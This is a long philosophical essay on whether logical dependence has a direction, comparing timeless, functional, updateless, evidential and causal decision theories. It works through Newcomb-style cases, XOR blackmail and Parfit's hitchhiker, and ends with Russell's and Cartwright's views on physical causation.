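In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher described a case where a theory that gives dependence no direction leads to a bad choice. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation, D, to depend on another, C. By his account, Yudkowsky defined dependence in terms of inference, saying that D depends on C if supposing various outputs for C lets us infer something new about D's output, given our limited logical knowledge.

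In Drescher's case, both boxes are transparent. The predictor runs a perfect simulation to find out whether the agent would take one box on seeing the million. He also runs a program that checks whether a very distant digit of π is 0. The agent knows the digit's position but can't compute its value, so she gives it a 10% chance of being 0. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of the two answers is yes.

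| | Digit is 0 | Digit isn't 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would take one box | Empty | Full |
| Agent would take both | Full | Empty |

The agent sees the million. She can infer that the digit isn't 0 if she takes one box and that it is 0 if she takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her choice. Suppose someone has promised her a billion dollars if the digit is 0. TDT would then value taking both boxes at $1,001,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000, even though she has no choice about a digit of π.

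Before she looked at the box, her choice was no evidence about the digit. The two became linked only when she saw something that depends on both. The same thing happens with ordinary causes. If either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake should think a burglary less likely, even though earthquakes don't prevent burglaries.

Yudkowsky considered two repairs. The first was a complete graph of mathematics showing which facts make which others true. He preferred the second, which was to treat mathematical knowledge gained by observing a physical object differently from knowledge gained by reasoning. Under it, the full box would be a physical node with one arrow from the simulation and another from the digit, so changing the agent's output would change the box but not π. He conceded that this looked a bit ad hoc.

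Drescher doubted that the two kinds of knowledge differ. When an automated theorem prover displays a result, we learn a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. The predictor could also calculate that the laws and starting state of the universe lead to a full box, then tell the agent while her eyes are closed. She would then learn the same information as a mathematical fact. Drescher also thought Yudkowsky's repair was circular, because it used the arrows to define dependence when the arrows were supposed to show which facts depend on which.

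Yudkowsky's repair does handle another case, in which a reliable predictor tells you that you and another player will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma, but the other player is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor learned that your moves match by working out what you would do. If you held the match fixed, you would conclude that cooperating makes the paper cooperate. Yudkowsky suggested that your decision controls something only if the two are correlated without anyone having already computed your decision. You could rely on a match that you proved by comparing two programs whose outputs nobody yet knew. Without some such restriction, he said, your decision would be correlated even with unrelated things such as the price of fish.

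This restriction leads to sensible advice, but it makes control depend on how someone discovered the match. A realist would ask what feature of the two programs the discovery reveals.

### Reading direction from independence

*Operationalizing FDT*, which makes the strongest recent case for realism about logical causality, argues that logical dependence has a direction. It claims that the intuition that some logical facts cause others "is pointing to something real". In Newcomb's problem, it argues, the agent's algorithm taking one box causes the box to be full, and not the reverse. The post also gives an arithmetic example. A positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart in exactly two cases (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). It is natural to say that 27 − 25 = 2 helps make it true that there are exactly two cases, and odd to say that this general fact makes 27 − 25 equal 2.

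The post proposes defining logical causality by conditional independence, as Pearl's method does for ordinary causes. It suggests, as a guess, that the rules for which variables are independent given which others are closely tied to why we have a concept of causality at all. If so, it wouldn't matter that we can't experiment on arithmetic.

Independence can reveal a direction. For example, let x be a distant binary digit of π, and let y be a distant binary digit of the square root of 2. An agent who hasn't computed either digit gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each and treats the digits as independent, so each of the four possible pairs of values has a probability of 1/4.

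| x | y | x AND y | x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a third variable, z, is x AND y, which is 1 only when both digits are 1. The agent learns nothing about y from x, but she learns something about z. The chance that z is 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2 if she learns that x is 1. Once she knows z, she can also learn about y from x. If z is 0, there is a 1/3 chance that y is 1, and this falls to zero if she learns that x is 1.

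If the graph were a chain from x through z to y, or if z were a common cause of x and y, then x and y would instead be dependent until she learned z and independent afterwards. Provided that none of the independences is a coincidence, the only graph on these three variables that fits is the one with arrows from x and y into z, so she can infer from the pattern of independence that z is the effect.

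Now let z be x XOR y, which is 1 when the digits differ. She can no longer infer anything about z from x alone, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every pair of variables is independent, and any two of them determine the third. The equations z = x XOR y, x = y XOR z and y = x XOR z are equivalent. The three variables are interchangeable, so she cannot tell from the probabilities which one is the effect.

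This doesn't prove that there is no direction. Suppose two fair coins control a lamp that lights when they land differently. The probabilities are the same as for the digits, yet we know that the coins cause the lamp to light, because turning over a coin changes the lamp, while changing the bulb doesn't turn over a coin. But nobody can change a digit of π, so someone who defines logical causality by independence has no other way to establish a direction.

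### Chains that fit in both directions

Independence also fails to orient simple chains. If a causes b and b causes c, then a and c are dependent, but b screens them off from each other. The same is true if c causes b and b causes a. By the rules of conditional probability,

p(a) × p(b | a) × p(c | b) = p(c) × p(b | c) × p(a | b)

because each side equals p(a, b) × p(b, c) / p(b). Any probabilities that fit the first chain therefore fit the second. They also fit a graph where b is the common cause of a and c.

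In Newcomb's problem, the agent's output determines the prediction, which determines what is in the box. Reversing both arrows in this chain gives a graph that implies the same independences, so these three variables don't support the post's claim that the output causes the money to be there and not the reverse.

The post admits that many graphs can fit the same probabilities but imply different results for interventions. But it argues that real causal graphs are "very rich", so if X doesn't cause Y, we can probably find some further dependence that proves it. For example, suppose the predictor is sometimes distracted, and always predicts two boxes when she is. She then predicts one box only if the agent's output is "one box" AND she isn't distracted. As in the AND example, this shows that the prediction is an effect of the output. It follows that the prediction causes the contents of the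 box, because if the contents were also a cause of the prediction, with no other link to the output, they would be independent of the output, and they aren't.

That is a good reply for Newcomb's problem, but the extra variable there is a physical fact about the predictor. A chain of mathematical facts would need other mathematical facts as its extra variables. Unrelated digits could serve for someone who hasn't computed them. The post gives no argument that there are always enough such facts, and its remarks about richness concern "actual causal graphs".

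The post's procedure cuts upstream links and discards downstream observations, so two graphs with the same independences can lead to different advice for an agent. This is a further difficulty for the post's position, which is concerned only with the independences and not with what equivalent graphs imply about interventions. The post tells the agent to start with an intuitive guess about the causal structure, then revise it until the independences are correct. When several graphs pass that test, the direction comes from her intuition. The post accepts that a proper formalization would not rely on the guess.

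### Whose independences?

All this requires probabilities for logical facts, and the post suggests three ways to get the independences. The simplest is to take them from the agent's own model of the world, which she needs anyway to act under logical uncertainty. But as with the two calculators, the dependence disappears once she knows the facts. To recover it, she would have to return to an earlier state of mind or erase some of the arguments she has learned, and the post gives no specific method for this.

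The result can also depend on what a person already knows. In the example z = x XOR y, every pair was independent. Now suppose she consults one calculator for x and another for y, each 90% reliable, and both show 1. She gives each digit a 90% chance of being 1 and still regards x and y as independent. But learning x now changes her estimate of z, which has a 10% chance of being 1 if x is 1 and a 90% chance if x is 0. The same holds for learning y. Since x and y are now the only independent pair, independence marks z as the effect.

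A second person instead consults calculators about x and z, and they show 1 for both. For her, x and z are independent and y depends on each, so judging by independence, y is the effect. The two people disagree about the direction even though the facts are the same and neither has made a mistake.

The post could exclude this example, since it tells agents never to update on observations, and both people would then go back to equal probabilities and find no direction. The same disagreement could still arise if each person reached her 90% by partial reasoning, because the post lets agents update to some extent on logical arguments. The post calls the boundary between evaluating an argument "internally" and using an external calculator "arbitrary and ugly".

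The second proposal replaces the agent's model with the market prices of a logical inductor. Rewinding then has a clear meaning, because the agent can look up the prices on a day when the theorem-prover hadn't yet settled the facts in question. But she has to choose the day. If the theorem-prover established that x AND y is 0 before it reached either digit, the prices in a well-functioning market would make the digits independent before that result and dependent after it. The prices also depend on which logical inductor she uses. All logical inductors must eventually agree on every sentence the theorem-prover settles, but by then the prices are 0 or 1 and no longer show any dependence.

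A realist can look for more stable probabilities in long sequences, such as the distant digits of π, where all logical inductors should settle on the same values. These probabilities might therefore describe a large family of similar statements. This makes the direction of dependence rely less on one person's ignorance. But every statement belongs to many families, and the realist would need to explain which one determines its causes.

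### Facts whose proofs overlap

The post's third proposal tries to avoid ignorance altogether. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string, K(X), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two strings share information to the extent that it takes less to describe them together than separately:

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

The post applies the same idea to facts by looking at their shortest proofs. Suppose one theorem's shortest proof takes 100 lines, another's takes 120, and both use the same 40-line lemma. Proving both together takes 180 lines, so they share 100 + 120 − 180 = 40 lines. If two facts share nothing, they count as independent. People often become confident of a mathematical claim without a proof, so the post would extend the measure to "heuristic arguments", which support a claim without proving it.

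This works even when we already know all the facts, which the author considers its great advantage. The author still wants to check whether the resulting graphs match intuition.

The formula is symmetric, so we can't infer a direction from two facts alone. As before, we have to infer it from independences among three or more. If the two theorems share nothing once we are given the lemma, the lemma may be their common cause, or it may be the middle of a chain from either theorem to the other.

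A commenter on the post raised another problem. Probabilities can show negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, but proofs can't, because a proof of A never makes B harder to prove. The joint proof is at worst about as long as the two separate proofs combined, so the amount they share never falls below zero.

Suppose both digits in the AND example are in fact 0. Someone who knows that z is 0 gives y a 2/3 chance of being 0, and learning that x is 0 lowers this to 1/2. That dependence helped to mark z as the effect. But given z = 0, a proof that x is 0 neither shortens nor lengthens a proof that y is 0, so the digits are independent by this measure. If x were 1 and y were 0, they would be dependent, since z = 0 and x = 1 together prove that y = 0. Whether an arrow appears would therefore depend on the digits' values, even though the rule connecting them is the same. Heuristic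 arguments might do better, since further considerations can weaken them, but the post doesn't develop a measure that accounts for this.

The lengths of proofs also depend on the proof system. Given the other usual axioms of geometry, we can assume that a line has exactly one parallel through any point outside it and prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, or assume the second and prove the first. Whichever we assume has a one-line proof. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, but no such limit applies to proof lengths when the proof system changes. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. If a realist says that one set of axioms is the natural one, the direction comes from whatever makes those axioms special rather than from proof length.

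Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf had already applied Kolmogorov complexity to ordinary causation. In 2010 they proposed the algorithmic Markov condition: given the shortest description of a thing's direct causes, the thing shares no further information with anything that isn't its effect. Using this condition doesn't require collecting frequencies. If two essays contain the same long and unusual passage, we infer a common source, though each essay exists only once. They also proposed a principle that can identify which of two variables causes the other. Roughly, if X causes Y, we should learn nothing from how X varies about the mechanism that turns X into Y, because the two arose independently. In the reverse direction, the descriptions of how Y varies and of what would turn Y into X usually overlap.

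Kolmogorov complexity provides a test of direction that ordinary conditional independence lacks, but the test is hard to apply to mathematics because it ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program can print as many digits of π as you like, so even a digit that would take centuries to compute can have a short description. Measuring proofs instead avoids this problem, but every theorem of arithmetic still follows from the same axioms, whereas a physical coin and lamp may be set up independently.

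### Histories instead of arrows

Garrabrant thinks Pearl's method is "cheating" because it starts with a given list of variables, and much of the work of inferring causes is hidden in the choice of that list. In *Finite Factored Sets*, he instead considers every way of dividing up a set of possible worlds.

Suppose there are four possible worlds, one for each pair of binary digits. Each combination of answers to "What is the first digit?" and "What is the second digit?" fits exactly one world. Garrabrant calls a set of questions like this a factorization. Another factorization consists of "What is the first digit?" and "Do the two digits match?" In a given factorization, the history of a variable is the smallest set of questions whose answers determine its value. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's but not all of it.

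In the first factorization, the first digit comes before the match. In the second, the match is a basic question, and the second digit comes last. To infer which factorization is right, the method searches for an order that holds in every model consistent with the known independences.

Suppose a machine sends a 0 or a 1 over a noisy line. It sends 1 with probability 0.9, and an error flips the digit with probability 0.1, whichever digit is sent. The received digit is then 1 with probability 0.82. The chance that an error occurred is about 1% if the received digit is 1, and 50% if it is 0. The error is independent of the sent digit but not of the received one.

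Pearl's method, applied to the two digits alone, shows that they are dependent but not which came first. Garrabrant adds a third variable, the error, which is whether the digits differ. Since the sent digit and the error are independent, their histories have nothing in common. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so the history of the received digit must contain both of the others. It is therefore larger than the history of the sent digit, so the sent digit comes first.

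The method works well for deterministic processes. One of Garrabrant's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The history of a cell after three steps is the block of 49 starting cells that could have affected it. A nearby cell at an earlier step has a smaller history inside that block, so it comes before the later cell. This shows that a computation can have a direction without any randomness in its rules.

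But the starting cells have to be free to vary. The product of 678 and 987 is the same in every possible world, so every fact about it has an empty history and none comes before another. To give these facts histories, we would have to add worlds where the product is different, either because we don't know the product or because we allow impossible worlds. Garrabrant lists "Logical Causality from Logical Induction" among possible applications and future work.

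The method doesn't find a direction in the XOR example with equal probabilities either. If all three pairs were independent for structural reasons, the three variables would have separate histories, yet any two would still determine the third. No factorization allows both unless all three variables are constant. Getting a direction would require treating one of the three independences as structural and the other two as coincidences, and that choice would determine which variable came last.

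### Which agent moves first

The question of direction also arises when two agents predict each other. Yudkowsky represents exact twins with one shared node, so neither twin's choice is upstream of the other's. Agents with different programs have to be modelled some other way. Commenters on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* discussed which of them moves "logically first", since the physical order doesn't settle it.

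Wei Dai suggested ordering agents by their ability to simulate each other. If Alice can fully simulate Bob but he can't simulate her, Bob moves first. He can treat her choice as conditional on his, while she has to take his as given. This order would rest on facts about code and computing power, not on how anyone chooses to draw the graph.

Yudkowsky objected that letting the weaker simulator move logically first would reward weakness. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who moves logically first can throw his steering wheel out of the window and leave the other to swerve. The better simulator would then regret her computing power, even though she could always use less of it. He argued that when both players want to move first, probably neither will, so the solution won't involve any fixed global order.

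Other commenters pointed out that moving second is sometimes better. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who can predict the other wins, and a buyer may prefer the seller to name a price first. Wei Dai agreed and thought these cases supported his link between order and simulation. But his rule doesn't determine who goes first when the players are evenly matched. The commenters imagined a rock-paper-scissors tournament where each program can read its opponent's code and run for exactly 100 million steps. A program could spend nearly all its time scrambling a number, then use the result to choose its move. Neither program would have time to simulate the other, so neither would go first.

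Simulation was meant to give logical dependence a direction, but it can also remove the dependence. Wei Dai described a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player has enough computing power to work out the first player's move. Once she knows that move, she has no uncertainty about it that could be correlated with her own choice, so she defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Both do worse than if she hadn't done the calculation. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his theory was incomplete about logical ordering and called this "the real key issue".

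Garrabrant discusses two programs that each cooperate after proving that the other will. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's, and an ordinary causal graph doesn't allow such a loop. He suggests that both programs are downstream of an abstract proof of cooperation. This removes the loop by adding a common cause, much as Yudkowsky's product node did for the calculators.

Decision theorists still talk about logical time. In a comment on Chris Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), a user named jessicata described an agent that commits to a policy "early in logical time", so that even predictors with little computing power will know what it will do. Here "early" means easy to work out. This gives a rough order that matters to predictors, but the order isn't causal. Finding that 2 + 2 = 4 takes less work than multiplying 678 by 987, but the first result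 doesn't cause the second.

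## Whether evidence alone would give the same advice

The direction of logical dependence matters to an agent only if it changes what she ought to do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't use causal arrows. If some version of EDT always gave the same advice as functional decision theory (FDT), decision theorists wouldn't need logical causality.

### A theory without arrows

Wei Dai proposed such a version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In it, a program, S, knows its own source code. It receives an input, X, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output. For each possible output Y, it works out what follows if S returns Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X, or runs a different subroutine with the same outputs as S on X, will then receive Y. Wei Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S.

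Wei Dai's theory is now known as updateless decision theory (UDT). S uses what he calls its "mathematical intuition" to work out how likely the various programs are to run in one way or another given each output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, without using a causal graph or performing surgery on one.

S doesn't explicitly update its probabilities on what it observes, either. Suppose an agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, he pays her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. If he predicts perfectly, a program that pays on heads ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. A program that refuses always ends up with $100. Under UDT, she pays even after seeing that the coin landed heads.

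The theory still reproduces ordinary learning where learning is useful. In another of Wei Dai's examples, a program has to give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. The best-scoring program outputs 1/2 for the first ball and, if it is red, 4/9 for the second.

In the August 2009 discussion, Wei Dai described Yudkowsky's theory as "causal" and his own as an "evidential" counterpart, and asked what advantage the causal approach had. One reply suggested that the difference might disappear for an agent who didn't update.

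FDT's proponents don't rule this out. Yudkowsky and Soares report in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope to replace graph surgery with conditioning on the decision function's output, which would give "an evidential version of FDT". Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical sentence. UDT has the same gap, since Wei Dai leaves open how mathematical intuition works. A realist may suspect that a good mathematical intuition would have to include something like the graph's arrows.

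### Controlling a distant twin

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that you can "control" events you have no causal contact with. In his main example, you are a deterministic AI system with a perfect copy light-years away, and both of you receive the same inputs. If you write a sentence on your whiteboard, the same sentence appears on your copy's. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000.

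The part of his argument about expectations needs only conditional probabilities, which EDT already uses. A causal agent who is almost sure that her copy will defect undervalues cooperating, just as she undervalues taking one box in Newcomb's problem. She knows that if she cooperates she should expect $1,000,000, but under CDT she uses an expected payoff that she doesn't believe.

The word "control" needs more defence. One commenter objected that only one of the two matching outcomes was ever possible, because the program was fixed before anyone copied it. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism, the view that we can choose freely even if earlier events determine our choices. In a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, and we still say that people control parts of it. If so, the copy's choice isn't beyond your control just because it is fixed. This answers the objection but leaves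 open what the control consists in.

In *notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares replied to Carlsmith that if a creature light-years away shares only your decision algorithm, neither of you controls the other, and the algorithm governs you both. Two people in one room can likewise do the same simple calculation about a game and make the same move. This sounds like logical causality, with the algorithm upstream of both choices. Carlsmith found the view coherent but expected that he and Soares would end up debating "the best way to talk". You would cooperate whether you say that you control the other's choice or that the algorithm governs both.

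A third description relies on counterfactuals about the past rather than on evidence or an algorithm. Schwarz discusses a puzzle that links a present choice to the state of the world 10,000 years ago. He cites Cian Dorr's argument that in a deterministic world, if you had acted differently, the distant past would have been different too. A version of CDT based on such counterfactuals would give the advice that Schwarz's opponent, Arif Ahmed, defends on evidential grounds. The same reasoning could lead a causal theorist to cooperate with her copy, so we can't use the twin case to determine which description is right.

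*Operationalizing FDT* adds a case in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and gives each copy a button. If at least two copies press it, the agent gets $1,000, but each press costs her $1. If all three press, she gains $997. A causal agent who expects neither of the others to press expects to lose $1 by pressing. If she expects both to press, she still expects her own press to waste $1, because two are enough. Pressing would pay only if exactly one other copy pressed, which can't happen.

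EDT and FDT both recommend pressing, so the case counts against CDT without favouring either of its rivals. CDT can do better if the copies can randomize, although the post stipulates that the agent is deterministic. Commenters on the post worked through a version with a $5 prize, where the best policy is to press with a probability of about 0.887, for an average gain of about $2.16. If the other two copies follow this policy, a causal agent does equally well whether or not she presses, so she has no reason to depart from it.

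### Cutting arrows and forgetting observations

Unlike in the cases so far, the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, sees a result of her choice before she makes it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT or ordinary EDT has nothing to gain by paying. She can foresee this, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves her to die.

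*Operationalizing FDT* describes a procedure in which an agent forgets what she has observed downstream of her output and cuts the arrows into that output. She could also do only one of these, or neither, so there are four possible procedures.

| | Keeps downstream observations | Forgets downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts incoming arrows | Refuses to pay | Pays (the post's version of FDT) |
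| Leaves incoming arrows | Refuses to pay (ordinary EDT) | Pays |

In the post, being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. An agent who remembers that she is in the city sees only the cost. If she forgets this, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth nothing, because the driver rescues only people who will pay. Cutting the incoming arrows makes no difference.

The bottom-right procedure is a variant of EDT, but it still uses arrows to determine which observations are downstream. A UDT agent doesn't need arrows even for that, because she never updates on observations.

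The post also advises against updating, because agents who update and also take credit for their copies' choices can count the same thing twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, and she can't remember an earlier awakening. Suppose that when she wakes she gives tails a probability of 2/3, because tails produces more awakenings. Suppose she also counts her winnings twice, because after tails she will place the same bet both times. She will then risk up to $4 to win $1 on tails, although with a fair coin she should risk at most $2. If she never updates, she has nothing to forget, and she needs the arrows only to determine what to cut.

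MacAskill would say that an agent who pays the driver once she is in the city gives up a guaranteed gain. Soares denies this in *notes on can you control the past*. He argues that if the driver predicts accurately, nobody reaches the city and then refuses to pay, so the agent should imagine that if she refused, she would be dying in the desert. Carlsmith replied that an objector might call this "flat out metaphysically wrong", which would be worse than giving up a guaranteed gain. Soares agreed that this is a valid objection to his real position.

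A follower of UDT can avoid the dispute. She can pay because programs that pay do better on average, while accepting that she is safely in the city whatever she does now. Someone who thinks she would literally be in the desert if she didn't pay also concludes that she should pay, but has to defend that additional claim.

### The letter about termites

EDT does go wrong in XOR blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem with an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who has read its source code. Yudkowsky and Soares use a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000 in damage. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these holds: she has termites, or she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because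 the predictor never threatens to cause any damage, as people would normally expect of a blackmailer.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The expected losses are:

paying: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

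refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Refusing is better by $990. It doesn't change her chance of having termites, only when she gets a letter.

A follower of ordinary EDT pays anyway. Once she has read the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean she has them and loses $1,000,000. If the predictor tried this every year, she would pay in 99 years out of 100 on average.

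Under CDT she refuses because nothing she does now can remove termites. But a causal agent who has the letter and termites thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had both, which would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake. Under FDT the letter depends on her program's output and the termites don't, so she compares the two rows of the table and refuses because that row is cheaper.

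Updateless EDT gives her the same answer without any arrows. Before she takes the letter into account, the fact that her program would pay is no evidence about termites, because only the letter, which depends on both, links the two. She therefore compares the same two rows, finds the same $990 difference and refuses. Cutting arrows wouldn't have helped an agent who took the letter into account, because no arrow runs from the termites to her output. XOR blackmail counts only against EDT that updates, although people often use it to argue for FDT over EDT.

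Carlsmith, who finds this case the most damaging to EDT, also describes a harsher predictor. Every year she writes to the homeowner, and she gives the homeowner termites if she predicts that the homeowner won't pay. A causal agent ignores the letters and gets termites every year. EDT and FDT agree again in this version. Followers of EDT pay, whether or not they update, and so do followers of FDT, because the termites now depend on the prediction.

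### When the link is a theorem

FDT and updateless EDT give different advice only if the link exists before any observation. *Operationalizing FDT* describes a purely logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in your life, before you have heard of updatelessness, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. You also find that burning the money isn't logically upstream of dying. You must then decide whether to burn it.

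Your chance of dying soon is zero if you condition on burning the money and 100% if you condition on keeping it, so the bottom-right procedure in the earlier table recommends burning it. Forgetting doesn't help, since neither the proof nor your death is downstream of your choice. The post's version of FDT first cuts the arrows into your output, which makes your chance of dying the same either way, so you keep the $10.

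The post questions whether anyone could be in this position. In the termite case, the agent learns from a trustworthy letter that exactly one of the two statements is true. But under either theory she can't update on a letter, so she would have to deduce the link by logic alone. It's hard to see how she could do that if burning the money had no logical influence on dying.

A shared mathematical cause might produce such a link. Suppose you are certain from the start that a bomb will go off if a distant digit of π is odd, and that your program burns money exactly when the same digit is even. You can then prove that you will either die or burn the money. But your program would be following the digit rather than weighing the options, so there would be little point in advising you. If your program does weigh the options, the proof has to account for how it does so, and it becomes harder to insist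 that your choice has no influence on the result. This doesn't prove that the case is impossible. The post also notes that some people think a decision theory should get conceivable cases right even if they turn out to be logically impossible.

An evidential theorist can also refuse to burn the money without using arrows. She can ask what she would have committed to before she found the proof, just as she considers the termite problem from her position before the letter arrived. This requires her to be updateless about logic as well as observations, and it isn't clear how far back she should go. Carlsmith asks whether she should reason from what she knew as a child, or from a state in which she doesn't yet know basic logical facts. FDT doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because anyone who defines the arrows by independence may also need an earlier state of ignorance.

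### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, an older example, smoking and cancer are correlated because a lesion causes both, not because smoking causes cancer. Critics of evidential decision theory (EDT) say it tells people to give up smoking just because quitting would be evidence that they are less likely to get cancer.

The standard reply is the "tickle defence", which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells. It uses the same reasoning that TDT applies to the smoking gene. Once an agent has noticed the urge, or tickle, to smoke, giving in to it is no further evidence that she has the gene, so even under EDT she should smoke if she enjoys it.

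The tickle defence fails if the agent can't notice how the lesion influences her. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to suppose that the lesion changes what she values and that she can't tell what her own values are. They agree that this is contrived, call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They prefer XOR blackmail because a follower of ordinary EDT pays there even if she knows herself perfectly, so the tickle defence doesn't help.

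The tickle defence can also undermine the evidential case for taking one box. If an agent knows enough about her own disposition, she learns nothing more about what the predictor expected by taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that extended versions of the defence lead an EDT agent to take both boxes. An evidential theorist who wants the million needs a defence that applies to the smoking lesion problem but not to Newcomb's problem.

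FDT's graph makes that distinction, since the prediction is downstream of her output and the lesion isn't. UDT can often make it too. If the lesion only produces an urge, which is part of the program's input, then learning that the program smokes when it has the urge gives her no evidence about who has the lesion, while learning that it takes one box gives her evidence about a predictor who studied the program.

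Carlsmith's test for control is to imagine practising with play money. In Newcomb's problem, you could take one box as often as you liked and find it full almost every time. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose half the population has the lesion and you live a million practice lives without ever smoking. If you never had the lesion in any of them, it would start to seem that your choice controlled it, and refusing to smoke would no longer seem silly. If you had it in about half of them, there would be no correlation to worry an EDT follower. *Operationalizing FDT* takes no position on whether EDT recommends smoking, or even on whether EDT is precise enough to give an answer.

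### What a disagreement could show

When FDT and updateless EDT give the same advice, an agent can decide what to do without modelling logical causality, but that doesn't prove logical causality isn't real. A sailor can use a tide table without knowing that the moon causes the tides. The agreement only removes one argument for realism, which is that nobody can choose well without believing in logical causality.

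Comparing outcomes won't settle the disagreement between the two theories. Among people who find the proof about the $10, everyone who burns the money lives and everyone who keeps it dies. But an FDT theorist could average over everyone who might have found such a proof. If their chance of dying is the same whatever their policy, those who would keep the money do better on average. The outcomes don't determine which group we should count, and the same problem arises in Schwarz's dispute with FDT's proponents over blackmail.

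*Operationalizing FDT* says a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", but its author is very uncertain whether their own intuitions are evidential or causal. A commenter saw a tension between this principle and the post's use of verdicts about cases to argue against CDT, and thought it would be better to ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences.

Many people would feel that burning the $10 is a waste because it doesn't save anyone's life. This is a reason to think rational choice is about what our acts bring about, not merely what they indicate. But the case stipulates that burning the money isn't logically upstream of dying, so this feeling isn't evidence that logical causality exists. Someone who doubts that "upstream" means anything here will doubt that the case has been fully described. To convince her, a realist would have to explain what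 makes the stipulation true or false without appealing to what the agent ought to do.

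## Whether physical causation is any more basic

People who call logical causality "only" a modelling device usually assume that physical causation is something more, which philosophers have doubted for over a century. If those philosophers are right, a realist about logical causality can ask why it has to meet a standard that physical causation fails.

### Russell's objection and Cartwright's reply

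In 1913 Bertrand Russell, in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He pointed out that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy.

Philosophers had supposed that science looks for laws of the form "same cause, same effect", but such a law is useless if the cause must include everything needed to guarantee the effect. Suppose you put a penny in a ticket machine, and an earthquake upsets the machine before your ticket comes out. The penny alone didn't guarantee the ticket, so you could add the absence of earthquakes to the cause, then the absence of power cuts, and so on. Once you include everything that could interfere, you have described a situation that will almost certainly never recur.

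Physicists use equations instead. Given the positions and velocities of the planets at one instant, they can calculate the positions at any other, earlier or later. Russell says in the essay, reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, that the future determines the past in exactly the sense in which the past determines the future. "Determine" here means only that one quantity is a function of others. It means the same in arithmetic, so on Russell's view dependence in physics has no more direction than the dependence a realist about logical causality already finds in arithmetic.

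We tend to think that a cause determines its effect but not the other way round, since many things can kill a man. Russell answered that this only reflects how vaguely we describe the death. If we describe the drinking of arsenic vaguely and the state of the whole world five minutes later exactly, one cause has many possible effects. The laws of classical mechanics don't restore the asymmetry either, because they allow the reverse of every process they allow, as Max Heitmann (2024) explains in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*. A film of two colliding billiard balls shows a lawful process whether it is played forwards or backwards.

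Nancy Cartwright (1979) agreed with Russell that causal laws can't be derived from laws of association, but argued that we still need them. Her example was a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. People who hold its policies tend to live longer, but buying one won't lengthen your life. To tell an effective strategy from a mere sign of success, we need to know what causes what. Making it dark wouldn't bring on the morning, although Russell was willing to call night the cause of day because day regularly follows it.

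Cartwright defends causal laws by their use in choosing strategies, and followers of FDT defend their logical arrows in the same way, saying that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is an effective strategy for getting a million dollars. But everyone agrees that we can test whether the insurance policy lengthens life by giving it to people chosen at random and seeing how long they live. The two sides disagree about whether letting a coin decide how many boxes to take would test the right thing. So Cartwright's argument supports logical causality only for someone who already thinks that one-boxing works.

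### Something that passes from cause to effect

In the 1990s, Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe tried to say what causation is in physical terms. On their account, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. Two processes interact causally when they exchange such a quantity, as when a cue ball gives momentum to the ball it strikes. A shadow moving along a wall has no momentum of its own, so its earlier positions don't cause its later ones.

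This excludes logical dependence. Nothing passes between the twins, and the product of 678 and 987 has no energy to give to a display.

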